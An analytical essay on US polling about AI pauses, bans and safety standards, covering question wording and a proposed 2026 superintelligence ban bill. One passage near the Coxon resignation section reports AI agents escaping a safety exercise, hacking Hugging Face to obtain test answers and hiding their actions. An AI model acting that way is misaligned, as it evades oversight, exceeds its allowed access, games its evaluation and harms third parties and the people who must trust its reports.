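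Each pairing can mislead when reported alone. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that without guardrails the public would rather "halt AI development entirely", based on a January 2025 pairing in which 48% chose a ban and 18% chose no regulation. That ban covered only systems larger than existing ones, so most AI development could have continued. The article also left out that the same respondents preferred safety mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%, as reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025).

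### Did voters want a ban or just some rules?

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The arithmetic mostly supports this, since at most a third of those who chose the ban in that pairing (21 ÷ 63) can also have preferred it to standards. The results for different groups support it too.

| Group | Chose the ban over no regulation (%) | Chose the ban over standards (%) |
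|---|---|---|
| Men | 58 | 21 |
| Women | 68 | 21 |
| Democrats | 73 | 26 |
| Republicans | 56 | 18 |
| Independents | 60 | 19 |
| Aged 18–34 | 64 | 24 |
| Aged 35–49 | 53 | 20 |
| Aged 50–64 | 61 | 19 |
| Aged 65 and over | 74 | 21 |
| With a four-year degree | 63 | 13 |
| Without one | 63 | 25 |

Women were ten points more likely than men to choose the ban over no regulation, and the oldest voters were 21 points more likely than those aged 35 to 49. Both gaps nearly disappeared when the alternative was standards, so the extra support came from voters who did not choose a ban when they could have standards. The gap between the parties shrank from 17 points to eight, and an eight-point gap is about as large as chance could produce in groups of this size.

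Education follows the opposite pattern. People with and without degrees were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, but those without were almost twice as likely to choose it over standards. People without degrees may have less faith in official rules, since 58% of them preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, compared with 68% of graduates. Careless answers could also have contributed if people without degrees gave more of them, because random choices push a pairing towards an even split and so raise the losing option's share.

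Opposition to having no regulation only partly explains these results, because the ban did worse against that option than standards did. When voters chose between standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Support for the ban was 15 points lower than support for standards overall, 22 points lower among men and 21 among Republicans, but only 8 points lower among women and 9 among Democrats.

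The institute's phrase also understates the importance of a second choice. In June 2026 federal officials were still arguing about whether to require companies to submit their most capable models for review before release, so federal policy was closer to the no-regulation option than to mandatory standards. Voters who would settle for standards may still sincerely want a ban if Congress never passes them.

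### Data centres as a check

The survey included a parallel set of questions about data centres, the buildings that house the computers for developing and running AI. Respondents first chose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and not allowing new ones, and they preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centres. Respondents preferred regulated data centres to unregulated ones by 73% to 6%.

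Support for the prohibition also depended on the alternative offered, but it fell by only 19 points, less than half the drop for the AI ban. Up to two-thirds of its supporters (38 ÷ 57) may have stayed with it, compared with at most a third for the AI ban. A plausible reason is that the guardrails applied mainly to AI systems, while neighbours may object to the building itself, including its noise and demand for electricity and water. If people leave a ban to the extent that the alternative addresses their reasons for wanting one, many of those who chose the AI ban over no regulation had worries that they thought standards could address.

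The same people answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so this is a check on the reasoning more than independent confirmation.

The AI Policy Institute treated the regulated option's win in one pairing as approval of that option. Its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), says that guardrails bring "majority support" and that majorities of both parties would accept a regulated data centre in their community. The party figures come from the pairing in which the only alternative was an unregulated data centre. When respondents could refuse data centres entirely, the regulated option fell short of a majority, and Democrats split 44% to 44%.

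### The 82% who want proof of control first

In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" that they can control them, 8% disagreed, and 10% were not sure. According to the AI Policy Institute's topline, 84% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 79% of independents agreed. Since 66% of voters chose standards over a ban, at least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) both made that choice and agreed with this statement.

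Those two answers are compatible because they concern different systems. A person can want companies to keep improving chatbots under safety rules and also want them not to build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. The statement also did not mention a law, so some people may have been describing how responsible companies should behave.

The standards option could even achieve what the statement calls for, because it required guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. If regulators enforced that requirement strictly, a company that could not control a smarter-than-human system could not meet the standard. Many respondents may have chosen standards because they read them as including this condition.

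The agree/disagree format made the statement easy to accept. Respondents saw no rival policy, and disagreeing meant letting companies build smarter-than-human AI without showing that they could control it. All three of the survey's statements about control favored caution, so they can't be used to measure acquiescence. If 8% to 15% of these voters agreed automatically, as estimated earlier for the Sentience Institute's survey, then 67% to 74%, still a large majority, agreed because of what the statement said.

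The lack of other answers probably inflated agreement more. Opposition to building superhuman AI on current terms was 18 points lower, at 64%, in a Future of Life Institute survey that offered several answers, though the two surveys also differed in samples and wording.

Agree/disagree questions don't always produce higher figures than questions that offer two options. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a topline dated 3 May and apparently from 2024, 50% of respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", but 83% of them chose slower progress when the only other option was faster progress.

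### Did the wording favour standards?

A supporter of a ban could object that the institute wrote the standards option to win. Under that option, guardrails would prevent AI from evading human control. Yet the institute's report summarises the case for regulation, whose supporters say nobody has solved that problem. Voters who believed the guardrails would work could expect both safety and better AI, so they had little reason to choose a ban. The winning option was also close to the institute's own position. Daniel Colson, its director, told TIME in 2024 that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" of AI development with guardrails.

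The January 2025 poll suggests that the promise of human control did not decide the result, because the standards option in that poll did not include the promise and still beat the ban by about three to one. But that option had a different appeal, since companies could release a model only after a government board certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. Both polls described standards that worked. A fairer test would include a warning that the standards might fail.

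The three pairings also contain no counterarguments, although the AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Other questions in the survey did include them. After reading that critics feared slower innovation and too much government control, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13% opposed it. After similar warnings, 65% supported a formal review process and 19% opposed it. So general criticism did not turn most voters against compulsory safety measures.

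Naming more specific costs might reduce support for regulation. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a national survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in which people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go. However, the AI Policy Institute's pairings also left out the costs of the ban, and stopping all progress beyond today's systems would probably cost more than regulating it. Adding costs to both options could easily leave the ban further behind.

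The order of the questions may also have biased the results. If the institute followed the order of its topline, voters had already read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control before they reached the pairings. An earlier poll makes it unlikely that the statements about control explain the results. In January 2026 the institute put nearly identical pairings, without those statements, to 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) shows that standards beat no regulation by 81% to 8% and a ban by 64% to 22%, while a ban beat no regulation by 62% to 20%. The institute's announcement, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), reports only the first result.

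### Caution against racing China

None of the pairings mentioned China, although competition with China is a common argument against restricting American developers. The institute had asked about it in late June 2024, in a poll of 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to make sure no country builds a powerful AI system, through safety rules and strict testing. Another 23% wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

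The question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people could choose it because they feared China. In July the institute asked whether a second Trump administration should prioritize keeping the country ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from AI. Safety led by 15 points, according to Robertson, whereas in June caution had led by at least 50 points (75 − 25) among supporters of each party. The questions differed in other ways, but caution's lead was much smaller when it no longer offered protection from foreign enemies.

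America's New Majority Project (2024), a sponsor with different politics, also concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can soften support for restrictions. Working with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, it surveyed 2,000 registered voters that May. A plurality thought that Chinese leadership was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but the project concluded that rapid development was still a minority position.

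More recent polls suggest that many Americans want both safety and leadership. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes an earlier national survey in which a majority favored U.S. leadership. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate.

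Before one question in the AI Policy Institute survey, on whether the United States should develop shared safety standards with other countries, voters read that opponents feared adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed, and among Republicans it was 49%. That was lower than support for any of the survey's proposals for testing or reviewing AI in the United States. The same warning would probably reduce support more for a ban that bound only American companies, since the ban would stop them from building anything more powerful while their Chinese competitors continued.

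## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the polls of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would impose a permanent ban. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey would have ended once research proved more powerful systems safe. The results of three polls from September seem to conflict on whether Americans want such a ban. The polling firm Data for Progress found 68% of likely voters in favour of the proposal, while CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Bryson Gillette, the firm behind the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, found 58% of registered voters opposed to companies building superintelligent AI.

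### What the bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The United States would seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence.

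The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

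The ban is unconditional, so it goes further than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's signatories called for in October 2025, which could end with a scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. The pause, by contrast, would end when the regulator had its rules in place, even if nobody had yet proved that advanced AI was safe. The announcement sets no deadline for the rules and no threshold for what counts as "advanced". Creating a cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take more than a year, so the pause might last much longer than the six months that pollsters asked about in 2023.

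Sanders and Casar published a summary with their announcement but not the bill's full text. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and it was unclear how much support the bill would get. A week later, the progressive news site Common Dreams described the bill as "soon to be introduced". On 30 October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that no federal AI laws had passed.

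### "And" or "or" in the definition

The sponsors have described the banned technology in different ways. Their announcement lists systems that "surpass human intelligence or have the capacity to overthrow human governments", and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down. Meeting any one of these descriptions would apparently be enough, because they are connected by "or". The ban would then cover a program of limited intelligence that reliably evaded shutdown, as well as a superhuman one that always obeyed.

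Sanders gave a narrower definition in a post that Axios quoted, describing superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can act on its own where people cannot control it. Common Dreams similarly described programs that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Under either description, superhuman AI that people could reliably control would be legal, so the permanent ban would work much like a conditional one. Casar's summary, that Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control", can be read the same way.

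Support for a ban could depend on whether a poll describes the AI as uncontrollable or only as smarter than humans. In ControlAI's British survey of January 2025, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, compared with 60% for smarter-than-human AI. A question that describes superintelligence as uncontrollable by definition will probably win support for a ban from people who would tolerate a superhuman system that stayed under control. "Surpass human intelligence" is also a lower threshold than the usual one for superhuman AI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Some voters could reasonably have thought that the ban would apply to products that would be on sale within months.

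### A pause and a ban in one question

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and published the results on 9 September. Common Dreams reports that 68% would support temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs, and 25% would oppose it, leaving 7% who took neither side. Assuming simple random sampling, the margin of error is ±2.7 points, so the majority is too large to be explained by sampling error.

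Respondents gave one answer to two proposals, a pause and a permanent ban. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled, and people who like only one half have no accurate way to answer it. Someone who hopes for superhuman AI once it is safe may welcome the pause and reject the permanent ban. Others may think superhuman AI is a fantasy and see no harm in banning it, but object to a pause that would hold up useful software. These respondents have to weigh the half they like against the half they dislike, and they won't all reach the same answer.

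If s is the share of these divided people who accept the whole package, then

support for the package = support for both + s × (support for one only)

Very different populations can produce the same 68% support for the package. Suppose that 28% of voters want both measures, 48% want only the pause and 2% want only the ban, and that four in five of those who want only one measure accept the package. Support is then 28 + 0.8 × 50, or 68%. But only 30% of voters want the ban, compared with 76% who want the pause, so the ban would lose a separate vote by a wide margin. Now suppose that 60% want both, 4% want only the pause and 12% want only the ban, and that half of those who want only one measure accept the package. Support is 60 + 0.5 × 16, again 68%, but 72% want the ban, more than the 64% who want the pause.

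These numbers are invented, but the first set is plausible. When Bryson Gillette surveyed adults for the Future of Life Institute in 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If opinion had barely changed since then, more than half of the package's supporters backed it without believing that superhuman AI should never exist. They may have cared most about the pause, or about Congress finally doing something.

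William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, said that week that the country needed "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction". He also said that AI could be of tremendous benefit to humanity. His remarks, as Common Dreams reports them, don't indicate whether he wants a permanent ban on anything, so a voter with the same views could sincerely have answered the poll either way.

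It is reasonable to ask about the permanent ban and the pause together, because the bill contains both and members of Congress would normally vote on it as a whole. Support for the package is the relevant figure for a politician deciding whether to publicly back the bill. That figure is misleading when campaigners cite it as support for a permanent ban, or when opponents of a permanent ban cite it as support for a pause alone. It is also an incomplete test of the bill, because the proposal that Common Dreams describes leaves out the prison terms and the new department.

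### Who asked, and what voters heard

Data for Progress is a progressive organisation, and both sponsors of the bill are on the American left. Common Dreams names no outside client for the poll. AI Impacts' warning about selective publication by the firm is relevant here, because the firm could easily have left a poor result for a progressive bill unpublished.

The Common Dreams report does not mention respondents being told any argument against the bill. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump was resisting a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Another familiar objection, which no pollster quoted, is that talk of an AI apocalypse is a form of industry hype, as Axios notes. If Data for Progress left such objections out, the 68% reflects opinion of the proposal before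 anyone has campaigned against it.

Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The nine-point gap between the parties was down from 17 points in June, when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between its own temporary ban and no regulation. How to interpret the Republican figure depends on whether the question named the bill's author, Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist. If it did, 63% of Republicans supported the proposal despite knowing he wrote it. If it didn't, the figure shows that Republicans like the policy, but some would probably drop their support after learning who wrote it.

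### "Slow development but not stop it"

CBS News, which has no campaign to promote on AI, published its poll on 18 September with the headline finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Its *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most respondents feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that many feared for jobs. Respondents also expressed optimism about scientific advances, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

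Respondents who said AI should not be stopped were therefore not expressing much confidence in it. Slowing down is a natural answer for someone who expects some AI systems to do serious harm and others to find new medicines.

The headline refers to AI development in general, but the bill would permanently ban only superintelligence. The network also appears to have polled all adults, not just voters. YouGov conducted the network's previous survey on the subject, CBS News (2026), in May with a sample of 2,064 adults, weighted by gender, age, race and education.

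A headline about what "Americans want" describes the most common view, but a sizeable minority may still want to stop AI altogether. It also doesn't show which ways of slowing AI would be acceptable to the people who want it slowed. Since a temporary pause is one way to slow a technology, someone could consistently tell CBS News that AI should slow down but not stop, and then support the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

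### Opposition to companies building it

Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. Mousicos presents the survey as the firm's own work and mentions no outside client. The firm still has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells public affairs and communications advice, and a survey showing that voters distrust AI companies helps publicize that business.

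For this survey the firm defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples. This is close to the usual meaning of superhuman AI, though again somewhat weaker. Unlike Sanders's definition, it does not include loss of control. Respondents judged that for themselves, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. Mousicos mentions no arguments for or against building one, so the definition may have been the only guidance voters had.

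The 58% opposed *companies* building superintelligent AI. Some may object to the companies more than to the technology, and might accept a public laboratory or an international project. Others may disapprove of what companies are doing without wanting Congress to make it a crime. The figure is therefore not an estimate of support for a ban, although most people who want a ban are presumably among the 58%.

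The two percentages do not show how often voters were opposed because they expected humans to lose control, though that is an obvious reason. At least 19% of voters held both views (58 + 61 − 100), and at most 58% did, so anywhere from a third of the opponents to all of them could have expected it. At least 3% of voters (61 − 58) expected humans to keep little or no control but did not say they were opposed. They may have been undecided, resigned to it, or in a few cases untroubled by it.

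Mousicos suggested that such fears could influence the midterm elections, which were days away when she wrote. The survey is weak evidence for that, because voters can oppose something in a poll without considering it when they choose a candidate.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

The table sets out the main differences.

| Poll | Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
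| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News | Americans in general | AI development | Slow it but do not stop it |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Both poll results can be accurate, because people can want to ban superintelligence without wanting to stop AI as a whole. In Public First's 2024 survey of British adults, 51% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea and 17% wanted an immediate ban on all new AI research, so at least 34% held the first view but not the second. If Americans have similar views, many of the people who told CBS News not to stop AI would also support a ban on superintelligence.

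Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. CBS News reports a contrast between slowing AI and stopping it, so people who wanted restraint could support something milder than a halt. Data for Progress asked whether voters supported or opposed one proposal, so anyone who preferred to slow AI by other means had to accept the package, reject it or say they were not sure. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation. A drop of that size would be enough to change a poll's result from "ban it" to "do not stop it", even if the technology in question were the same.

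Either difference could explain the contrast, but the two September polls can't show which mattered more because they differ in both. Sponsorship isn't needed to explain the contrast, because the AI Policy Institute's two results came from a single survey.

The 10-point gap between 68% and 58% is harder to interpret. It is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about four points before accounting for weighting, and probably below six even with heavy weighting. Bryson Gillette's question should have been easier to agree with, because disapproving of companies is a smaller step than supporting a law. But the Data for Progress question included a pause, and it may have described a technology that nobody could control.

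Undecided voters could also explain much of the gap. Only 7% took neither side in the Data for Progress poll, so 73% of those with an opinion supported the proposal (68 ÷ 93). If 20% were undecided in Bryson Gillette's survey, about the same as in YouGov's pause polls of 2023, then 72% or 73% of those with an opinion opposed companies building superintelligence (58 ÷ 80). The two shares would then be almost equal, though the questions were somewhat different.

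### Before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, the day before Data for Progress released its results, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of caring more about winning the AI race than about protecting the public. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that many of his colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

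Other insiders publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind scientist, worried instead about the power that a few laboratories were accumulating. Sanders cited warnings like these, which Common Dreams collected, as evidence that the federal government had to act.

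Data for Progress had almost certainly finished most or all of its interviews by then, since it had to weight and write up the results before publishing them the next day. The resignation therefore does not explain the 68%. But the poll came at a turbulent time for AI. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged in the preceding weeks that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. In one case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, attacked the software company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, Axios reports.

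CBS News published its results ten days after Coxon resigned. If his warning had made people much more willing to halt AI, the CBS poll should have shown more support for stopping. Its result was instead milder than that of Data for Progress, and the timing makes this difference harder to explain. This is another reason to attribute the difference to the questions.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. About two weeks earlier, 63% of Republicans had supported the pause and ban. Unless Republicans had become less worried while the country as a whole became more worried, at least a third of them supported the proposal without regarding the risks as very serious. Some may have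 thought the risks moderately serious and the bill a sensible precaution. Others may have supported it because they had not yet heard a reason to reject it.

By the time Bryson Gillette interviewed voters at the end of the month, even the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump had met several of them at a summit. Quinnipiac University Poll, for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and AP-NORC, for the survey described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed Americans in the same weeks. Coxon's complaint was about the conduct of two companies, and Bryson Gillette asked about companies building superintelligence, so the news could well have increased opposition on that question. Measuring the effect would require an identical question asked before 8 September.

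## How question wording changes the result

Support for restricting AI ranges from 21% to 82% in the table below. Both figures come from the same 1,007 people in one AI Policy Institute survey. The questions differed in the AI systems they asked about, their answer formats and the alternatives they offered. The table compares the main polls on these features. A dash marks a detail missing from published summaries of the poll.

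| Poll | Date | Object | Action | Alternative offered | Definition given | Format | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Apr 2023 | Some AI development | Six-month pause | None | None | Support/oppose | 69 for, 13 against |
| Rethink Priorities | Apr 2023 | Some AI development | Pause | None | None | Support/oppose, with neutral | 51 for, 25 against |
| Sentience Institute | May–Jul 2023 | AI smarter than humans | Ban, no condition | None | None | Agree/disagree | 63 for, of those with an opinion |
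| AI Policy Institute | Jul 2023 | Advanced AI research | Legally enforced pause | None | – | Support/oppose | 49 for, 25 against |
| AI Policy Institute | Sep 2023 | Superintelligence | Prevent through regulation | – | – | – | 63 for |
| Public First (UK) | 2024 | Superintelligence | Try to create it | None | Much more intelligent than any human | Good or bad idea | 51 bad, 21 good |
| ControlAI (UK) | Jan 2025 | Smarter-than-human AI | Prohibit | – | – | – | 60 for |
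| Future of Life Institute | Sep–Oct 2025 | Superhuman AI | Develop it | Several, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | Yes, with arguments | Choose one | 30 never, 34 only once safe |
| AI Policy Institute | Jun 2026 | AI more powerful than today's | Ban until proven safe | No regulation | None | Forced choice | 63 ban, 17 no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Jun 2026 | AI more powerful than today's | Ban until proven safe | Mandatory standards | None | Forced choice | 21 ban, 66 standards |
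| AI Policy Institute | Jun 2026 | AI smarter than humans | Do not build until controllable | None | None | Agree/disagree | 82 agree, 8 disagree |
| Data for Progress | Sep 2026 | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Pause one, ban the other for good | None | – | Support/oppose | 68 for, 25 against |
| CBS News | Sep 2026 | AI in general | Stop | Slow down | – | – | Slow it, do not stop it |
| Bryson Gillette | Sep 2026 | Superintelligent AI | Companies build it | None | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | – | 58 against |

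### Experiments and comparisons between polls

Only a split-sample experiment isolates the effect of wording. It randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so the groups differ only in what they read, apart from chance. Separate polls usually also differ in date, sample and sponsor.

Those other differences can matter a lot. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% of Americans in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and estimated 70% in favour and 21% against. Opinion may have changed in between, or the samples may have differed. Many of the gaps in the table are smaller than the 15-point difference in support between these two polls.

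In April 2023, YouGov ran the clearest split-sample test among these polls, using three versions of its pause question, but the test was too small to detect an effect of less than about eight points. Some other comparisons used the same respondents for every version. The AI Policy Institute put all three of its pairings to everyone in June 2026, and the Sentience Institute showed everyone two opposite statements about regulation. Date, sample and sponsor can't explain those results, but people who have just answered one version may notice what changed in the next or try to be consistent.

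There is weaker evidence about how the other features, which are a safety condition, a neutral answer, a definition and the word "ban", affect opinions about superhuman AI. It comes mainly from comparisons between separate polls, supplemented by experiments on other subjects.

### A safety condition

A phrase such as "until proven safe" allows people with opposite hopes to give the same answer. People who never want superhuman AI can accept a conditional ban because it stops the work now, and people who look forward to superhuman AI can accept it because the ban will end.

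The best comparison of questions with and without a condition comes from two 2026 polls. In June, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control. In September, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, with no condition in the question. The 24-point gap is larger than the one between the two polls on a federal agency, so the condition probably contributed. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the June question also used an agree/disagree format.

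The Future of Life Institute's survey gives a rough idea of how many people would support an unconditional ban if it were the only ban a pollster offered. Most of the 30% who said "never" would accept it. The 34% who wanted proof of safety first would have to choose between no ban and one that stays in place even after safety is proven, and nobody knows how they would split. Support could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

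Pollsters could measure the effect of a safety condition more directly by copying a randomised experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years from now and believed that its largest model had subjective experience. One group read that there were safeguards, another read that there were none, and a control group read neither statement. All three groups then rated their support for the project. A poll could describe a project to build superhuman AI in the same three ways.

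### A rival option

When a poll asks about a proposal on its own, people who support it are comparing it with whatever they imagine would happen otherwise. If the question names an alternative, respondents compare the proposal with that instead.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed experiments on two ways of balancing a question. Changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?" made little difference to the results. Changing it to "Do you favour X or Y?" often made a large difference, in many cases because Y raised new issues and so changed the choice. A support/oppose question like the one from Data for Progress therefore looks balanced, but adding "oppose" has little of the effect that naming a real alternative would have.

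The best example comes from the AI Policy Institute, which paired the same temporary ban with different alternatives. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when it was mandatory standards. Most of that drop reflects a real preference for mandatory standards, so it would be a mistake to treat one figure as the true level of support and the other as a distortion.

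How a question describes the alternative to slowing AI also matters. In a 2023 poll listed by AI Impacts, Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "unchecked development of AI" while 21% chose government regulation slowing it down. Few people would defend "unchecked" development of anything, and the result was much closer, 56% to 35%, when Data for Progress set a message in favour of slowing AI against one opposed to it.

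Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the AI Policy Institute's June report. The report treats this range as a measure of how framing affects support, but the questions also differed in substance, from national-security testing to a review like the one for new drugs. Comparing question formats is more informative. Average support for oversight was 68% in the five forced-choice questions and 65% in the three support/oppose questions, which included arguments on both sides. Average opposition was between 18% and 19% in both formats.

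### A neutral or "don't know" answer

People often give an opinion because an interviewer seems to expect one. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have heard of. About 30% expressed an opinion anyway. When the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less.

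A stronger filter is to ask people first whether they have an opinion on the subject. This typically raised the share with no opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points, and by more on an unfamiliar topic, but it usually did not change the balance of opinion among the rest.

That combination could push support for a ban below half without changing the ratio of supporters to opponents. Suppose 60% support a ban, 20% oppose it and 20% are unsure, roughly as in the British polls. If a filter moved another 20% to 25% of the sample into "no opinion" and the rest still divided three to one, support would be 41% to 45% and opposition about 14% to 15%. The fall would be smaller in an online poll that already displayed "not sure", because some of the people moved by the filter would have chosen that option anyway.

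Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. Kalton and Schuman report that it raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 points in another. Presser and Schuman found that the extra neutral answers came from both sides in proportion to their size, but in two of three experiments by Kalton and his colleagues, they did not. Pollsters therefore can't safely assume that a neutral option leaves the balance between the two sides unchanged.

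The 2023 polls on pausing AI are the closest comparison. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 20% of respondents were neutral and only 4% said they didn't know, so the neutral option seems mostly to have attracted people who would have told YouGov they were not sure. This is probably why it changed the totals less than the older experiments would suggest.

### Agreeing with a statement

Schuman and Presser tested acquiescence with two opposite statements. One was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States, and the other was the reverse. If people had responded only to the content, the share agreeing with the first statement would have matched the share disagreeing with the second. Instead, 59.6% agreed with the first, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

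The gap of about 16 points is slightly larger than the 8% to 15% of automatic agreement estimated earlier from the opposite statements on AI regulation that Bullock and colleagues analysed, so the AI estimate is not unusually high. The effect of format was also not limited to one year. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes how researchers converted an agree/disagree item about women in politics into a forced choice for half the sample of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The change affected the answers in 1974, and the effect generally reappeared in 1982.

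The best comparison of question formats on AI is within the June 2026 survey. The three agree/disagree statements about human control drew 82% to 86% agreement, while the eight questions on federal oversight, which all presented an opposing side, drew 59% to 78% support. Some of the gap is due to content, since it is hard to object to an "off switch". But only 6% to 8% disagreed with the three statements, and the agree/disagree format probably explains at least some of that low opposition.

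### What respondents read first

Text before a poll question can tell people what the subject is and suggest which considerations are relevant. Someone who has never thought about superhuman AI may have little else to base an answer on.

YouGov's April 2023 experiment is the fairest test of how wording affects support for a pause on AI development. Mentioning the open letter changed support by no more than four points, well within the margin of error. The surrounding questions may matter more, judging by the seven-point gap between the Sentience Institute's two 2023 results on banning sentient AI.

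Experiments on question order often find no effect. But Kalton and Schuman highlight a pattern from studies of abortion and of driving standards, in which order affected answers to a general question but not to a specific one on the same issue. General questions about how to regulate AI, such as the AI Policy Institute's pairings, may therefore be more sensitive to order than specific ones.

### Definitions and human-sounding language

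The way a question describes AI can change the answers even when the rest of the question stays the same. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. In the Rethink Priorities poll in April, which had no such description, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance.

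The think tank suggested that Monmouth's phrase might make people imagine hostile machines. Its own question also offered more gradations of good and harm, which would draw people away from the middle answer, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 27 points lost by the middle answer (46 − 19) had gone to "more good", the total would have been 36%, 12 points short of 48%. The description, the sample or a change in opinion must account for the rest.

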